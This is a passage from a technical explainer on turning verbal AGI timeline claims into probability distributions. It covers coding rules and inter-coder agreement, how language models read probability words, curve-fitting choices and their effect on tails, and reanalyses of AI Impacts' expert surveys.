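A coder can apply this to a whole collection by choosing one target event and comparing every claim with it. If a claim is about something harder than the target, such as superintelligence in Altman's remark, only its lower limits on F carry over. If it is about something easier, such as automated programming, only its upper limits carry over. This is more cautious than Armstrong's rule of using the date unchanged, but it leaves more statements without a usable median.

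For many pairs of events, neither implies the other. jessicata's list includes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median of 2028 for AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. It also includes Hassabis's estimate of three to five years for AI that can invent a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis. An AI might manage either one first, so a coder should treat them as separate events.

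### Who should do the coding?

Armstrong chose all 95 dates himself, so nobody knows how often a second person using the same rules would have chosen the same dates. We can't learn this from AI Impacts' recoding, because the group also changed the rules.

To get a second opinion, Armstrong published two copies of the dataset in *AI timeline prediction data*, one with his dates and one without. He asked readers to use the copy without his dates, decide on their criteria in advance, and publish their results whether or not they matched his. This is close to blind double coding, which social scientists use to check judgements of this kind and which could also be used for AGI claims.

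1. Write the rules before reading the claims, including what to do with "within", "could" and ranges.
2. Remove the speakers' names.
3. Have two people code every claim separately, without seeing each other's answers.
4. Measure how well they agree before they discuss anything.
5. Resolve the differences, and publish both original sets of answers along with the final one.

Armstrong and Sotala recommend something similar to the second step for judging non-experts' predictions. If hiding the name is impossible, they suggest asking whether the prediction would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. Coders who know the speaker may read "likely" as stronger from a famous enthusiast than from an unknown sceptic. But hiding names also removes useful information, because a speaker's other forecasts can help show how they round or what they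 mean by a word. One solution is to code each claim blind first and record any later correction separately.

The fourth step needs a measure of agreement. The simplest is the share of claims on which the coders agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 claims implies that AGI is more likely than not by 2030. Both answer yes for 40 claims and no for 35, so they agree on 75%. The first coder answers yes 55 times and the second 50 times. If they had answered at random with those frequencies, they would have agreed on 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 50% of the claims. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance.

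Standard kappa treats all disagreements alike, so a disagreement between 2030 and 2031 counts as much as one between 2030 and 2060. For dates and probabilities, the average gap between the coders' values is more informative. High agreement also doesn't mean the coding is right. If the rules require halving every "within" period, two careful coders will both do so, even when that doesn't fit the speaker's meaning.

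Without fixed rules, two coders will probably seldom assign exactly the same number to a verbal claim. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people in the United States to interpret sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Participants chose the probability they thought the speaker had in mind, in steps of five percentage points. Averaged over 14 expressions, two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer about 18% of the time. Coders who shared a table assigning a value to each word would avoid most of these differences.

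### Language models as coders

A language model could code thousands of statements in the time a person needs for a few dozen. The decision to use one depends partly on whether it interprets probability words the way people do.

Belem and colleagues gave ten models the same task as their human participants and scored each answer by the percentage of people who had given it, which they call proportional agreement. If 25% of people read "likely" as 70%, a model that answers 70% scores 25. Always choosing the most popular answer would score 27.6 on average, and individual people scored 17.6. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than individual people, led by Gemini with 25.4 and GPT-4 with 24.4. The models were good at giving the typical answer, but their answers varied much less than people's.

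Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared whole distributions of answers and reached a less favourable result. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from those of 123 people for 12 of 17 expressions, and GPT-3.5's for 11. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely", by 10 for both "probable" and "unlikely", and not at all for "almost certain" or "about even". Each model's median for "highly likely" also differed by 10 points between English and Chinese prompts. For the claim "AGI is likely by 2030", an error of 15 points is larger than half the width of the human range.

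These models are now old. In August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, reported results for 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 expressions stands for, then compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave very similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but somewhat higher numbers for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

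Some people place "possible" near zero and others near 50%, a split that the human average hides. The models' average matches the second group. If a model codes "AGI is possible by 2030" as 51%, the number reflects only the higher reading, and the coder would not see from the answer that the lower one is also common.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fits, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stands for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For four of the smaller models, the average difference was more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

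Asking for an explanation is an unreliable fix because it increased the differences between models, even though it usually made each model's answers more consistent. One small model, GPT-5.4 nano, sometimes reversed the scale while explaining its answer and gave "impossible" a probability of 90%.

A more serious problem for AGI claims is that a model's own beliefs can affect how it interprets someone else's words. Belem and colleagues tested this with general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. For example, a speaker might believe it "likely" that a certain city is the capital of Peru, and the model had to estimate the speaker's confidence, whether or not the speaker was right. The six best models' estimates were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

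A model that gives AGI by 2030 a low probability may well assign a lower number to "possible by 2030" than a model that gives it a high one. The size of this effect for such claims is a guess, because AGI by 2030 isn't known to be true or false. Human coders have a similar bias. Petridis and colleagues tested the words without statements, so their results don't show whether newer models are still biased this way.

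Using two models instead of two people would not solve the problem. The models may share a bias from similar training data, which would make them agree often even when they are wrong. Running one model twice is an even weaker check, because it mostly measures how random the model's answers are.

Statements that a model has written or summarised need extra care. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities people attach to 115 expressions and checked how well they predicted whether a model's hedged answers were correct. These probabilities were often informative but sometimes failed badly, doing worse than chance for GPT-4o on one set of maths problems. They then estimated separate values for each model from its record of right and wrong answers. If a model is right 80% of the time when it writes "possible", then "possible" means about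 80% in that model's answers. A coder who works from an AI-written summary of an interview may be coding the model's choice of word instead of the speaker's, so it is better to use the transcript.

### Keeping the uncertainty in a word

Coders often replace a word with one number, an interval or a threshold, and AI Impacts' "more likely than not" is an example of a threshold. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase by a whole distribution over probabilities instead. They use beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1 and have two parameters, a and b. If a survey gives a mean m and a variance v for a phrase, the parameters are

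a = m · k and b = (1 − m) · k, where k = m(1 − m)/v − 1

For "likely", the mean answer in the quiz described earlier is 0.726. With a standard deviation of 0.10, chosen here to roughly fit the quiz's percentiles, k is 18.9, a is 13.7 and b is 5.2. The middle 80% of this distribution runs from about 59 to 85%, close to the quiz's 60 to 85%. A coder can use the distribution in the next step instead of a single value of 73%.

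### Can a model extract the forecast?

An automated coder has to find the claim and identify its parts before it can interpret a word like "likely". A commenter on jessicata's list proposed a program that would gather the predictions of about 100 prominent AI commentators, use a language model to convert them to a standard format, and score them. The commenter did not report any test of the idea.

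Wang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the task on hospital records. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model, to find each medical condition in a radiology report and the phrase expressing the radiologist's confidence, as in "likely pneumonia". They report good accuracy on about 150 X-ray reports they had labelled by hand. Accuracy was slightly lower on CT reports, probably because those are more detailed.

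AGI claims are harder to extract. Radiologists use a fairly standard vocabulary and describe a patient's present condition, so the model did not have to work out a deadline. For an AGI claim, it would have to find all the parts listed in the first section, which an interview may spread over several answers or even several speakers, as in Hassabis's exchange with the moderator at Davos.

There doesn't seem to be a published test of how accurately language models code dated AGI forecasts. A good test would have two people code a sample of transcripts blind, then compare the model's coding with each person's, separately for each part of the claim. A single overall score could hide the most damaging errors, since a model might copy every year correctly and still attach half of them to the wrong event.

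## How is a full distribution fitted to one, two or three points?

After coding a claim, a converter usually has one to three points on F(t) and needs the values at every other date. The points don't determine those values, so the converter must also assume how the chance of AGI's arrival changes over time. In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the speaker made the claim.

### One point

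The simplest assumption is that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving in every year. This gives an exponential distribution:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of arrival per year. If the speaker's median is m years away, F(m) is one half, so e^(−λm) is also one half, and

λ = ln 2 / m ≈ 0.693 / m

The invented claim B, "My median is 2032", is dated the end of December 2026. If 2032 means the start of that year, the median is 5 years away and λ is 0.139, which means a 12.9% chance of arrival in each year that begins without AGI. The 90th percentile comes when e^(−λt) has fallen to 10%, which takes ln 10 / λ, or 16.6 years.

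A lognormal curve with the same median needs a second number, the spread σ. Its percentiles are

t_q = m · exp(z_q · σ)

where z_q is the matching percentile of the standard bell curve: −1.28 for the 10th percentile, 0 for the median and 1.28 for the 90th.

| Curve with a median of 5 years | Chance by the end of 2027 | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 12.9% | October 2027 | August 2043 (16.6 years) |
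| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | Under 0.1% | August 2029 | Mid-2036 (9.5 years) |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 5.4% | May 2028 | January 2045 (18.0 years) |

All three curves match what the speaker said, but their 90th percentiles are up to eight and a half years apart, and their probabilities for the next twelve months differ by a factor of about 200. If "2032" means the middle of the year, the constant-chance curve's 90th percentile moves to April 2045.

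The constant-chance rule is convenient because it needs only one point. But it always makes the coming year the most likely year of arrival, even when the median is distant, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before. The rule therefore doesn't fit the view of someone who thinks AGI needs several more years of research.

The rule also works when the known point isn't the median. If F(d) = p, then

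λ = −ln(1 − p) / d, and the median is d · ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p))

If someone says "AGI is likely by 2030" at the end of 2026, d is 4 years. Reading "likely" as 75% puts the median at the end of 2028. The low reading from the quiz, 60%, puts it in January 2030, and the high reading, 85%, puts it in June 2028.

AI Futures Project made a similar conversion when it compiled the history of Kokotajlo's forecasts. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and the organisation suggests that this "maybe means something like 2070 median". With a constant chance and 22 years to 2040, λ is 0.0162 and the median is 42.8 years away, in about 2061. Counting from a different month in 2018, or to the end of 2040, gives medians between 2060 and 2063. In early 2020 he gave 40% by 2040. The organisation reads this as a median of about 2050, while the constant-chance rule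 gives 2047.

The organisation gives no formula for its readings. A lognormal with a spread of 1.6 would roughly reproduce both, with medians of 2069 and 2050, but it would put the 90th percentile of the 2018 forecast almost 400 years away. A constant annual chance, combined with a 35% probability that AGI never arrives, would also turn 30% by 2040 into a median of 2070. The readings are probably rough guesses that allow for a long tail. Still, the nine-year gap between 2061 and 2070 comes entirely from the conversion, since both dates are based on the same number from Kokotajlo.

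### Two points

With two points, a converter can work out the spread of a lognormal instead of choosing it. If the 10th percentile is t₁₀ and the median is t₅₀, the percentile formula gives t₁₀ = t₅₀ · exp(−1.2816σ), so

σ = ln(t₅₀ / t₁₀) / 1.2816

The 90th percentile is then as many times later than the median as the median is later than the 10th percentile:

t₉₀ = t₅₀² / t₁₀

If someone gives a 10% chance of AGI within 3 years and 50% within 10, the fitted lognormal distribution has a σ of 0.94 and a 90th percentile of 33.3 years. For any two different probabilities, given for times t₁ and t₂, σ is ln(t₂/t₁) / (z₂ − z₁) and the median is t₁ · exp(−z₁σ), where z₁ and z₂ are the standard normal quantiles of those probabilities.

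The gamma distribution, which AI Impacts has used for its surveys of AI researchers, also has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) · ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. No simple formula turns two percentiles into k and θ, so a computer has to search for them. It can find the shape k for which the median is 10/3 times the 10th percentile, then stretch the curve until the median is 10 years. This gives a shape of about 1.87 and a scale θ of about 6.5 years, which puts the 90th percentile 23.9 years away. A Weibull curve, F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^k), fitted to the same two percentiles puts it 21.5 years away.

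Three standard curves agree on the first half of the forecast but differ by almost twelve years on its 90th percentile. They differ because the rate of arrival, given that AGI has not yet arrived, changes differently over time in each. Under the lognormal, this rate peaks at about 9% a year around year 7 and has fallen below 6% by year 33. Under the gamma, it keeps rising, from 10% a year in year 10 to almost 13% in year 24, and levels off at about 15%. Under the Weibull, it rises without limit.

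The choice between these curves therefore implies a belief about AI. If ten years pass without AGI, one person may conclude that researchers are getting close, and another that the problem is harder than it looked. The gamma and the Weibull suit the first view better, and the lognormal suits the second. Someone who says only "10% within three years, 50% within ten" hasn't said which view they hold.

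### Three points

A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points, because two points already determine it. A lognormal passes through a 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile only if t₁₀ · t₉₀ = t₅₀², where t is the number of years from the start date. The dates Legg gave in 2011 nearly satisfy this. A lognormal that starts in 2011 and passes through his 10th percentile of 2018 and his median of 2028 has its 90th percentile at 2052, and he said 2050.

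A lognormal fits the three points of the invented claim D exactly (10% after 4 years, 50% after 14 and 90% after 49), because 4 × 49 = 14². The table compares the lognormal with three other curves for the same claim, including a metalog, which is explained below.

| Curve for claim D | By end of 2028 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2060 | By end of 2075 | 95% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between the points | 5% | 30% | 73% | 90% | Not determined |
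| Lognormal | 2% | 33% | 82% | 90% | 2096 |
| Metalog, on the logarithm of time | 3% | 32% | 83% | 90% | 2102 |
| Gamma through the first two points | 3% | 31% | 90% | 97% | 2069 |

The gamma distribution reaches 90% in 2061, fourteen years before the speaker's date. Up to the median, the curves agree to within about three percentage points. They can differ much more between 2040 and 2075, and even the curves that match the speaker's probabilities in both years are ten percentage points apart in 2060.

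A converter who wants to keep a two-parameter curve has to decide which misses to tolerate. A loss function gives each candidate curve a penalty for missing the points, and the fitting program looks for the curve with the lowest penalty. If p_i is the probability the speaker gave for time t_i, the two common choices are

squared error = Σ (p_i − F(t_i))²

log loss = −Σ [p_i · ln F(t_i) + (1 − p_i) · ln(1 − F(t_i))]

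Squared error penalizes a miss of ten percentage points equally everywhere on the curve. The penalty is 0.01 whether 50% becomes 60% or 90% becomes 100%, although the second change removes all doubt. Because a curve cannot exceed 100%, 0.01 is also the largest penalty squared error can give for overshooting a 90% point. Under log loss, the penalty grows without limit as F approaches 100%.

Suppose a survey respondent gives AGI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 150. This is a reasonable opinion for someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or fail altogether. The two loss functions give very different best-fitting lognormals for these answers.

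| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 150 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | 10 years |
| Lognormal, least squares | 10% | 50% | 99.99997% | 10 years |
| Lognormal, log loss | 21% | 36% | 92% | 17 years |

Least squares matches the early points but not the late one. The respondent gave a one-in-ten chance that AGI takes longer than 150 years, and the fitted curve gives one in 3.6 million. Log loss preserves the respondent's uncertainty about the distant future but moves the median from the stated 10 years to 17. Log loss is the better choice for anyone who cares about the tails, though no loss function can make a curve of the wrong shape fit all the points.

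It is possible to avoid the choice by using a curve with three parameters that can pass through all three points. Decision analysts often use the metalog for this. It gives the date for each probability q directly, and for a waiting time, which can't be negative, it works on the logarithm:

ln t_q = a + b · L + c · (q − 0.5) · L, where L = ln(q / (1 − q))

Putting the three points into this formula gives three equations, which determine a, b and c. If c is 0, as it is for claim D, the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale.

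The metalog works only if the median lies between about 17 and 83% of the way from the 10th percentile to the 90th on the logarithmic scale. Outside this range, the formula produces a curve that runs backwards in places. The respondent's median of 10 years is 20% of the way from 5 to 150 on that scale, just inside the range. If the 10th percentile had been 9 years instead of 5, the metalog would have failed.

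Interpolation joins the points with straight lines or a smooth curve, so it can match any consistent set of answers. The converter still has to choose the scale. For the respondent above, straight lines on ordinary time reach 70% after 80 years, straight lines on the logarithm of time after 39, and the metalog after 23. All three pass exactly through 50% at 10 years and 90% at 150. Interpolation also doesn't cover the period after the last point, so the converter has to add a tail by hand.

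### Making room for "never"

Every curve so far eventually reaches 100%. To allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives, the converter uses the formula from the first section, F(t) = p · G(t), where p is the probability that AGI ever arrives.

1. Choose p, from what the speaker said or by a stated assumption. It has to be at least as high as the highest probability the speaker gave for any date.
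2. Divide each stated probability by p.
3. Fit G to the results with any of the methods above.
4. Multiply the fitted curve by p.

If the earlier forecast of 10% within 3 years and 50% within 10 also includes a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, dividing both probabilities by 0.8 gives 12.5% and 62.5%. A lognormal through these points has a spread of 0.82 and a median of 7.7 years, which is the median if AGI arrives at all.

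| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 33.3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of never | 23% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 20% chance of never | 24% | 50% | 77% | 80% |

The two forecasts are nearly identical for the first ten years. A claim about only the near future therefore doesn't show whether the speaker thinks AGI might never arrive, and a distribution that leaves out that possibility may still be accurate for the early years.

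If the speaker's percentages already assume that AGI will arrive, the converter should skip the second step. In this example, that puts the unconditional median at 13.5 years instead of 10.

Fitting a distribution to a few dates can produce a chance of never that the forecaster didn't state. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland made a forecast in 2021 for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did). It was roughly "more than" 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. A lognormal through the first two points gives 83% by 2100, which is 16 points too high. If we also fit p, the probability that transformative AI ever arrives, the lognormal passes through all three points when p is 69%. The fitted forecast then has a 31% chance of never and about a 2% chance of arrival after 2100.

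Lifland's three figures are equally consistent with the remaining third of the probability falling over the next few centuries, on never, or on some of each. A converter who reports "31% never" as Lifland's opinion would be attributing to him a number that comes from the lognormal.

### How AI Impacts fits its survey

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half of the researchers gave the number of years until a 10, 50 and 90% chance of each milestone. The other half gave the probability of each milestone within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers, then takes the mean of the curves at each date. The widely quoted 50% chance by 2047 is a point on this average curve.

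Adamczewski (2024) repeated the analysis with different choices at each step in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He first asks why we should fit curves at all, given that respondents typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves. For a single question in a single format, he thinks the raw answers may be better. But combining answers given as years with answers given as probabilities requires full curves, and so does comparing surveys whose forecast periods start on different dates.

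His main objection to the gamma is that it often misses the answers, and he shows nine examples from the worse half of the fits. The typical fit is acceptable, but in roughly the worst 15% the curve passes close to two answers and far from the third, which is always the 10% or 90% answer. Least-squares fitting causes this, as it did for the respondent with a 150-year tail.

In one of Adamczewski's examples, the researcher had also given a 90% chance within 150 years. The fitted gamma distribution gives more than 99.98%, which is almost ten percentage points higher. The fit raised the researcher's odds from 9:1 to about 7,000:1, a factor of about 780. The same factor would turn an even chance into 99.9%.

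He recommends log loss for anyone who keeps the gamma, and found that it avoids these extreme errors. He himself prefers smooth interpolated curves that pass through every answer. The algorithm behind them is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check the results. He also tried the Weibull and the generalised gamma. After many trials he concluded, without proving it, that the generalised gamma can't match every set of three points, even though it has three parameters.

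Changing the loss function or the family of curves hardly moved the averaged curve. Adamczewski suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones, but writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

This result is much more reassuring for surveys than for individual claims, because a survey has hundreds of respondents with three answers each, and a curve that runs too high for one person may run too low for another. When someone converts a single executive's "10% within three years, 50% within ten", there are no other respondents to offset the error, and the choice between a lognormal and a gamma distribution moves the 90th percentile by nine years.

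The combined curve also isn't a gamma, even though AI Impacts built it from gammas. It gives a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which are 4 and 24 years after the survey. A single gamma through these points reaches 80% in about 2077, but the combined curve doesn't reach it until 2110, because averaging forecasts that disagree produces a longer tail than most of them have individually. A lognormal through the same two points comes closer, reaching 80% in about 2101.

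### Wording and averaging matter more

The largest differences in the survey come from the wording of the questions. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do this for every *occupation*. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, even though the questions seem almost equivalent, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

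The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations, or imagined companies adopting the machines, although the question was only about feasibility. They also answered questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the one about all occupations. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume no major disruption to science.

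The last difference is too small to explain the gap alone. In Adamczewski's figures, the occupations curve reaches only 20% in 2051, when the tasks curve is already above 50%. If the condition were the only difference, the average researcher would have to put the chance of no major disruption to science at 40% (20/50) or less. This is only a rough check, because it treats the average curves as if they belonged to one person.

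The format of the answer also affects the forecast. For the tasks question, the combined median was 34 years away (2057) among researchers who gave probabilities for fixed periods, and 17 years away (2040) among those who gave years for fixed probabilities. The survey combined the two groups with equal weight because neither format was known to be more accurate.

In an example from Adamczewski, researchers asked for the probability that AI could fully automate a retail salesperson's job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Of those asked instead for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects as a limitation of expert surveys.

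The other choice with a large effect is how to average the distributions. Adamczewski takes the median probability at each date instead of the mean. He also combines the tasks and occupations questions with equal weight.

| Question | Curves | Average | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
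| Both | Interpolated | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculated median for occupations, 2110, differs slightly from the published 2116. The bottom row changes three things, but the 80% column shows the effect of combining the two questions by a median. A mean would give an 80% date between 2110 and 2843, while the median gives 2103, earlier than either.

This happens because opinions about occupations are lopsided. For 2040 and 2060, most researchers gave very low probabilities, and a minority gave high ones that pulled up the mean but not the median. For 2500, most were nearly certain, and a sceptical minority pulled the mean down. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, so it suggests more certainty.

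Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low". He says he chose it for convenience, because taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. The choice is therefore close to arbitrary, yet it has a large effect on the result. He has high confidence in the interpolated curves, but they change almost nothing.

### Reporting two points

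Adamczewski advises writers to give two points from the distribution because a single year is easy to misread. In his short version, researchers think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. Where there is more space, he would add how much researchers disagree. The middle half gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103.

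He also wants charts to show this disagreement. The published chart has a narrow band around the average curve. The band shows only how precisely a sample of this size measures the average, but a casual reader could take it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the researchers' own curves would cover almost the whole chart.

Two points are clearly better than one, because they show the spread and discourage readers from treating the median as a prediction. But the result still depends on the analyst. With the original method and the tasks question, following the same advice would give "20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110".

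Adamczewski's case for combining tasks and occupations rests on how people cite the survey. He looked at 20 articles that cited it and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only the tasks result and one gave both. The six therefore omitted that a similar question produced a date 69 years later. A combined figure prevents this selective reporting, but it describes an event somewhere between the two definitions, which no respondent was asked about.

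### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts has since run the survey again. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports answers from people who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake.

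The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached 50% in each of the four surveys.

| Year of survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecasts moved earlier again on both questions. The gap between them narrowed but is still much larger than the change from one survey to the next, and AI Impacts still can't say why it is so wide. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

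Some of the difference between survey results can come from how the answers are processed. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result for tasks as 2059, and small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that the organisation planned to use his new code for future surveys. That code can reproduce the old gamma method or replace it, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites anyone to run their own version. Portfolio gives the new dates but not the fitting method, so the five-year shift for tasks may not be entirely a change of opinion.

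The delay in publication matters when fitting a new curve to these results. The 50% date of 2042 was about 17 years away when the researchers answered. Under a constant yearly chance, a 17-year median implies about a 7% chance that AGI would arrive between the survey and its publication. It didn't arrive, so anyone who starts a new curve in September 2026 and keeps the median at 2042 is assuming that the researchers would have slightly raised their yearly chance of AGI in the meantime.

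## How wide should the distribution around a bare date be?

The invented claim B, "My median is 2032", fixes only one point on the curve. With the median five years away, the curves fitted to it earlier put the 90th percentile anywhere from 9.5 to 18 years away, and the claim gives no reason to prefer one of them. A bare "2032" gives no more information, even if the speaker means a median. Whoever converts the claim has to estimate the width from other people's forecasts, the errors of past forecasts, or changes in the speaker's own forecast.

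### Borrowing the width from other people

Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers, before any curve fitting, from the half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey who answered in years.

| Years until the chance reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, median answer | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| All tasks, middle 70% of answers | 2–20 | 7–50 | 15–100 |
| All occupations, median answer | 40 | 70 | 100 |
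| All occupations, middle 70% of answers | 10–100 | 20–200 | 35–500 |

Dividing the survey's three median answers by the middle one, then multiplying the results by the speaker's own median, gives a range around that median. For a median of five years, the answers about tasks give an 80% range of 1.3 to 12.5 years, and the answers about occupations give 2.9 to 7.1 years. Claim B's range would then run from spring 2028 to mid-2039 using the task answers, or from late 2029 to early 2034 using the occupation answers. The task range is more than twice as wide, though both come from the same survey.

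This scaling assumes that uncertainty grows in proportion to distance, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that. The median for occupations is 3.5 times as far away as the median for tasks, but the gap between the 10% and 90% answers is only a third larger (60 years against 45). If relative width does shrink with distance, a date five years away should have a wider range, relative to its distance, than either question gives. The difference could also come from the wording of the questions, which had large effects throughout the survey.

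A second problem is that the 5, 20 and 50 years are medians across people, taken separately for each question, so perhaps no one gave all three. Suppose two groups of three people answer as follows.

| | 10%, 50% and 90% answers | 90% answer divided by 10% answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1, 10, 40 | 40 |
| | 5, 20, 100 | 20 |
| | 5, 25, 50 | 10 |
| Group 2 | 2, 5, 10 | 5 |
| | 10, 20, 50 | 5 |
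| | 5, 30, 60 | 12 |

Both groups have median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, so the ratio of the highest median to the lowest is 10 in each. But the typical respondent's own ratio is 20 in the first group and 5 in the second. To estimate the width of a typical person's distribution, a converter should calculate each respondent's ratio and then take the median of those ratios.

In the 2023 survey, the 10% date for tasks was a quarter of the way to the median whether researchers were asked for years or for probabilities within fixed periods. The median answers from those asked for probabilities were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. These dates are twice as late as the ones from researchers asked for years. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) showed a similar effect, with asking for years producing timelines 57% shorter than asking for probabilities.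 This comparison supports only the early side of the tasks range. It can't check the late side because the fixed periods ended too soon to show a 90% date, and it can't check the range for occupations because the median answer there was still only 10% after 50 years.

The survey's published combined curve is the wrong source for the width, because it includes disagreement between researchers as well as each researcher's own uncertainty. A few people with very early dates are enough to raise the probability it gives to early dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047 for tasks, and 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116 for occupations. Scaled to a median five years away, both curves put the 10th percentile less than ten months away, much earlier than the median answers do.

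Other sources give different widths. Müller and Bostrom report median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for all their respondents, with separate figures for groups such as the most-cited AI authors and members of a Greek AI association. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives three percentiles from each of three named people, which is less common. They forecast the arrival of Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table scales all of these forecasts to a median of five years, counting Müller and Bostrom's dates from 2012 and the three individual forecasts from August 2026.

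| Source of the width | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, tasks | 1.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 2023 survey, occupations | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 1.8 | 11.3 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Müller and Bostrom, Greek association | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | 1.7 | 15 |
| Halstead, Automated Coder | 0.9 | 48 |
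| Lifland, Automated Coder | 1.2 | 65 |

The 10th percentiles all fall within about two years of each other, but the 90th percentiles range from 7 to 65 years. Even among the three people who work most closely together, the 90th percentiles differ by a factor of more than four. These three gave their long tails for an easier milestone than AGI, and they assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Without that assumption, the tails would be even longer.

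Part of this disagreement is about how far to trust a model. All three start from the same forecasting model and adjust its output by judgement. As AI Futures Project explains, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways of setting up the model gave him similar dates. Halstead thought the model's 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Anyone who uses one of these widths to convert a bare date is therefore also adopting that forecaster's view of how reliable the model is.

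### Using past errors

Statisticians can use the errors of past forecasts to build a range around a new one, without asking the forecaster how sure they are. Williams and Goodman described this method in *A Simple Method for the Construction of Empirical Confidence Limits for Economic Forecasts* (1971). They go through a historical series in order, make a forecast at each point using only the data up to then, and compare it with what happened next. They then use the collected errors to set the range for the next forecast, called an empirical prediction interval.

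Adapted to dates, the method has four steps.

1. Collect past forecasts that named a date for some technology and were made in a similar way.
2. For each, divide the actual wait by the predicted wait. A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast and 2 means that the wait was twice as long.
3. Sort the ratios and find their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.
4. Multiply the new forecast's wait by each of them.

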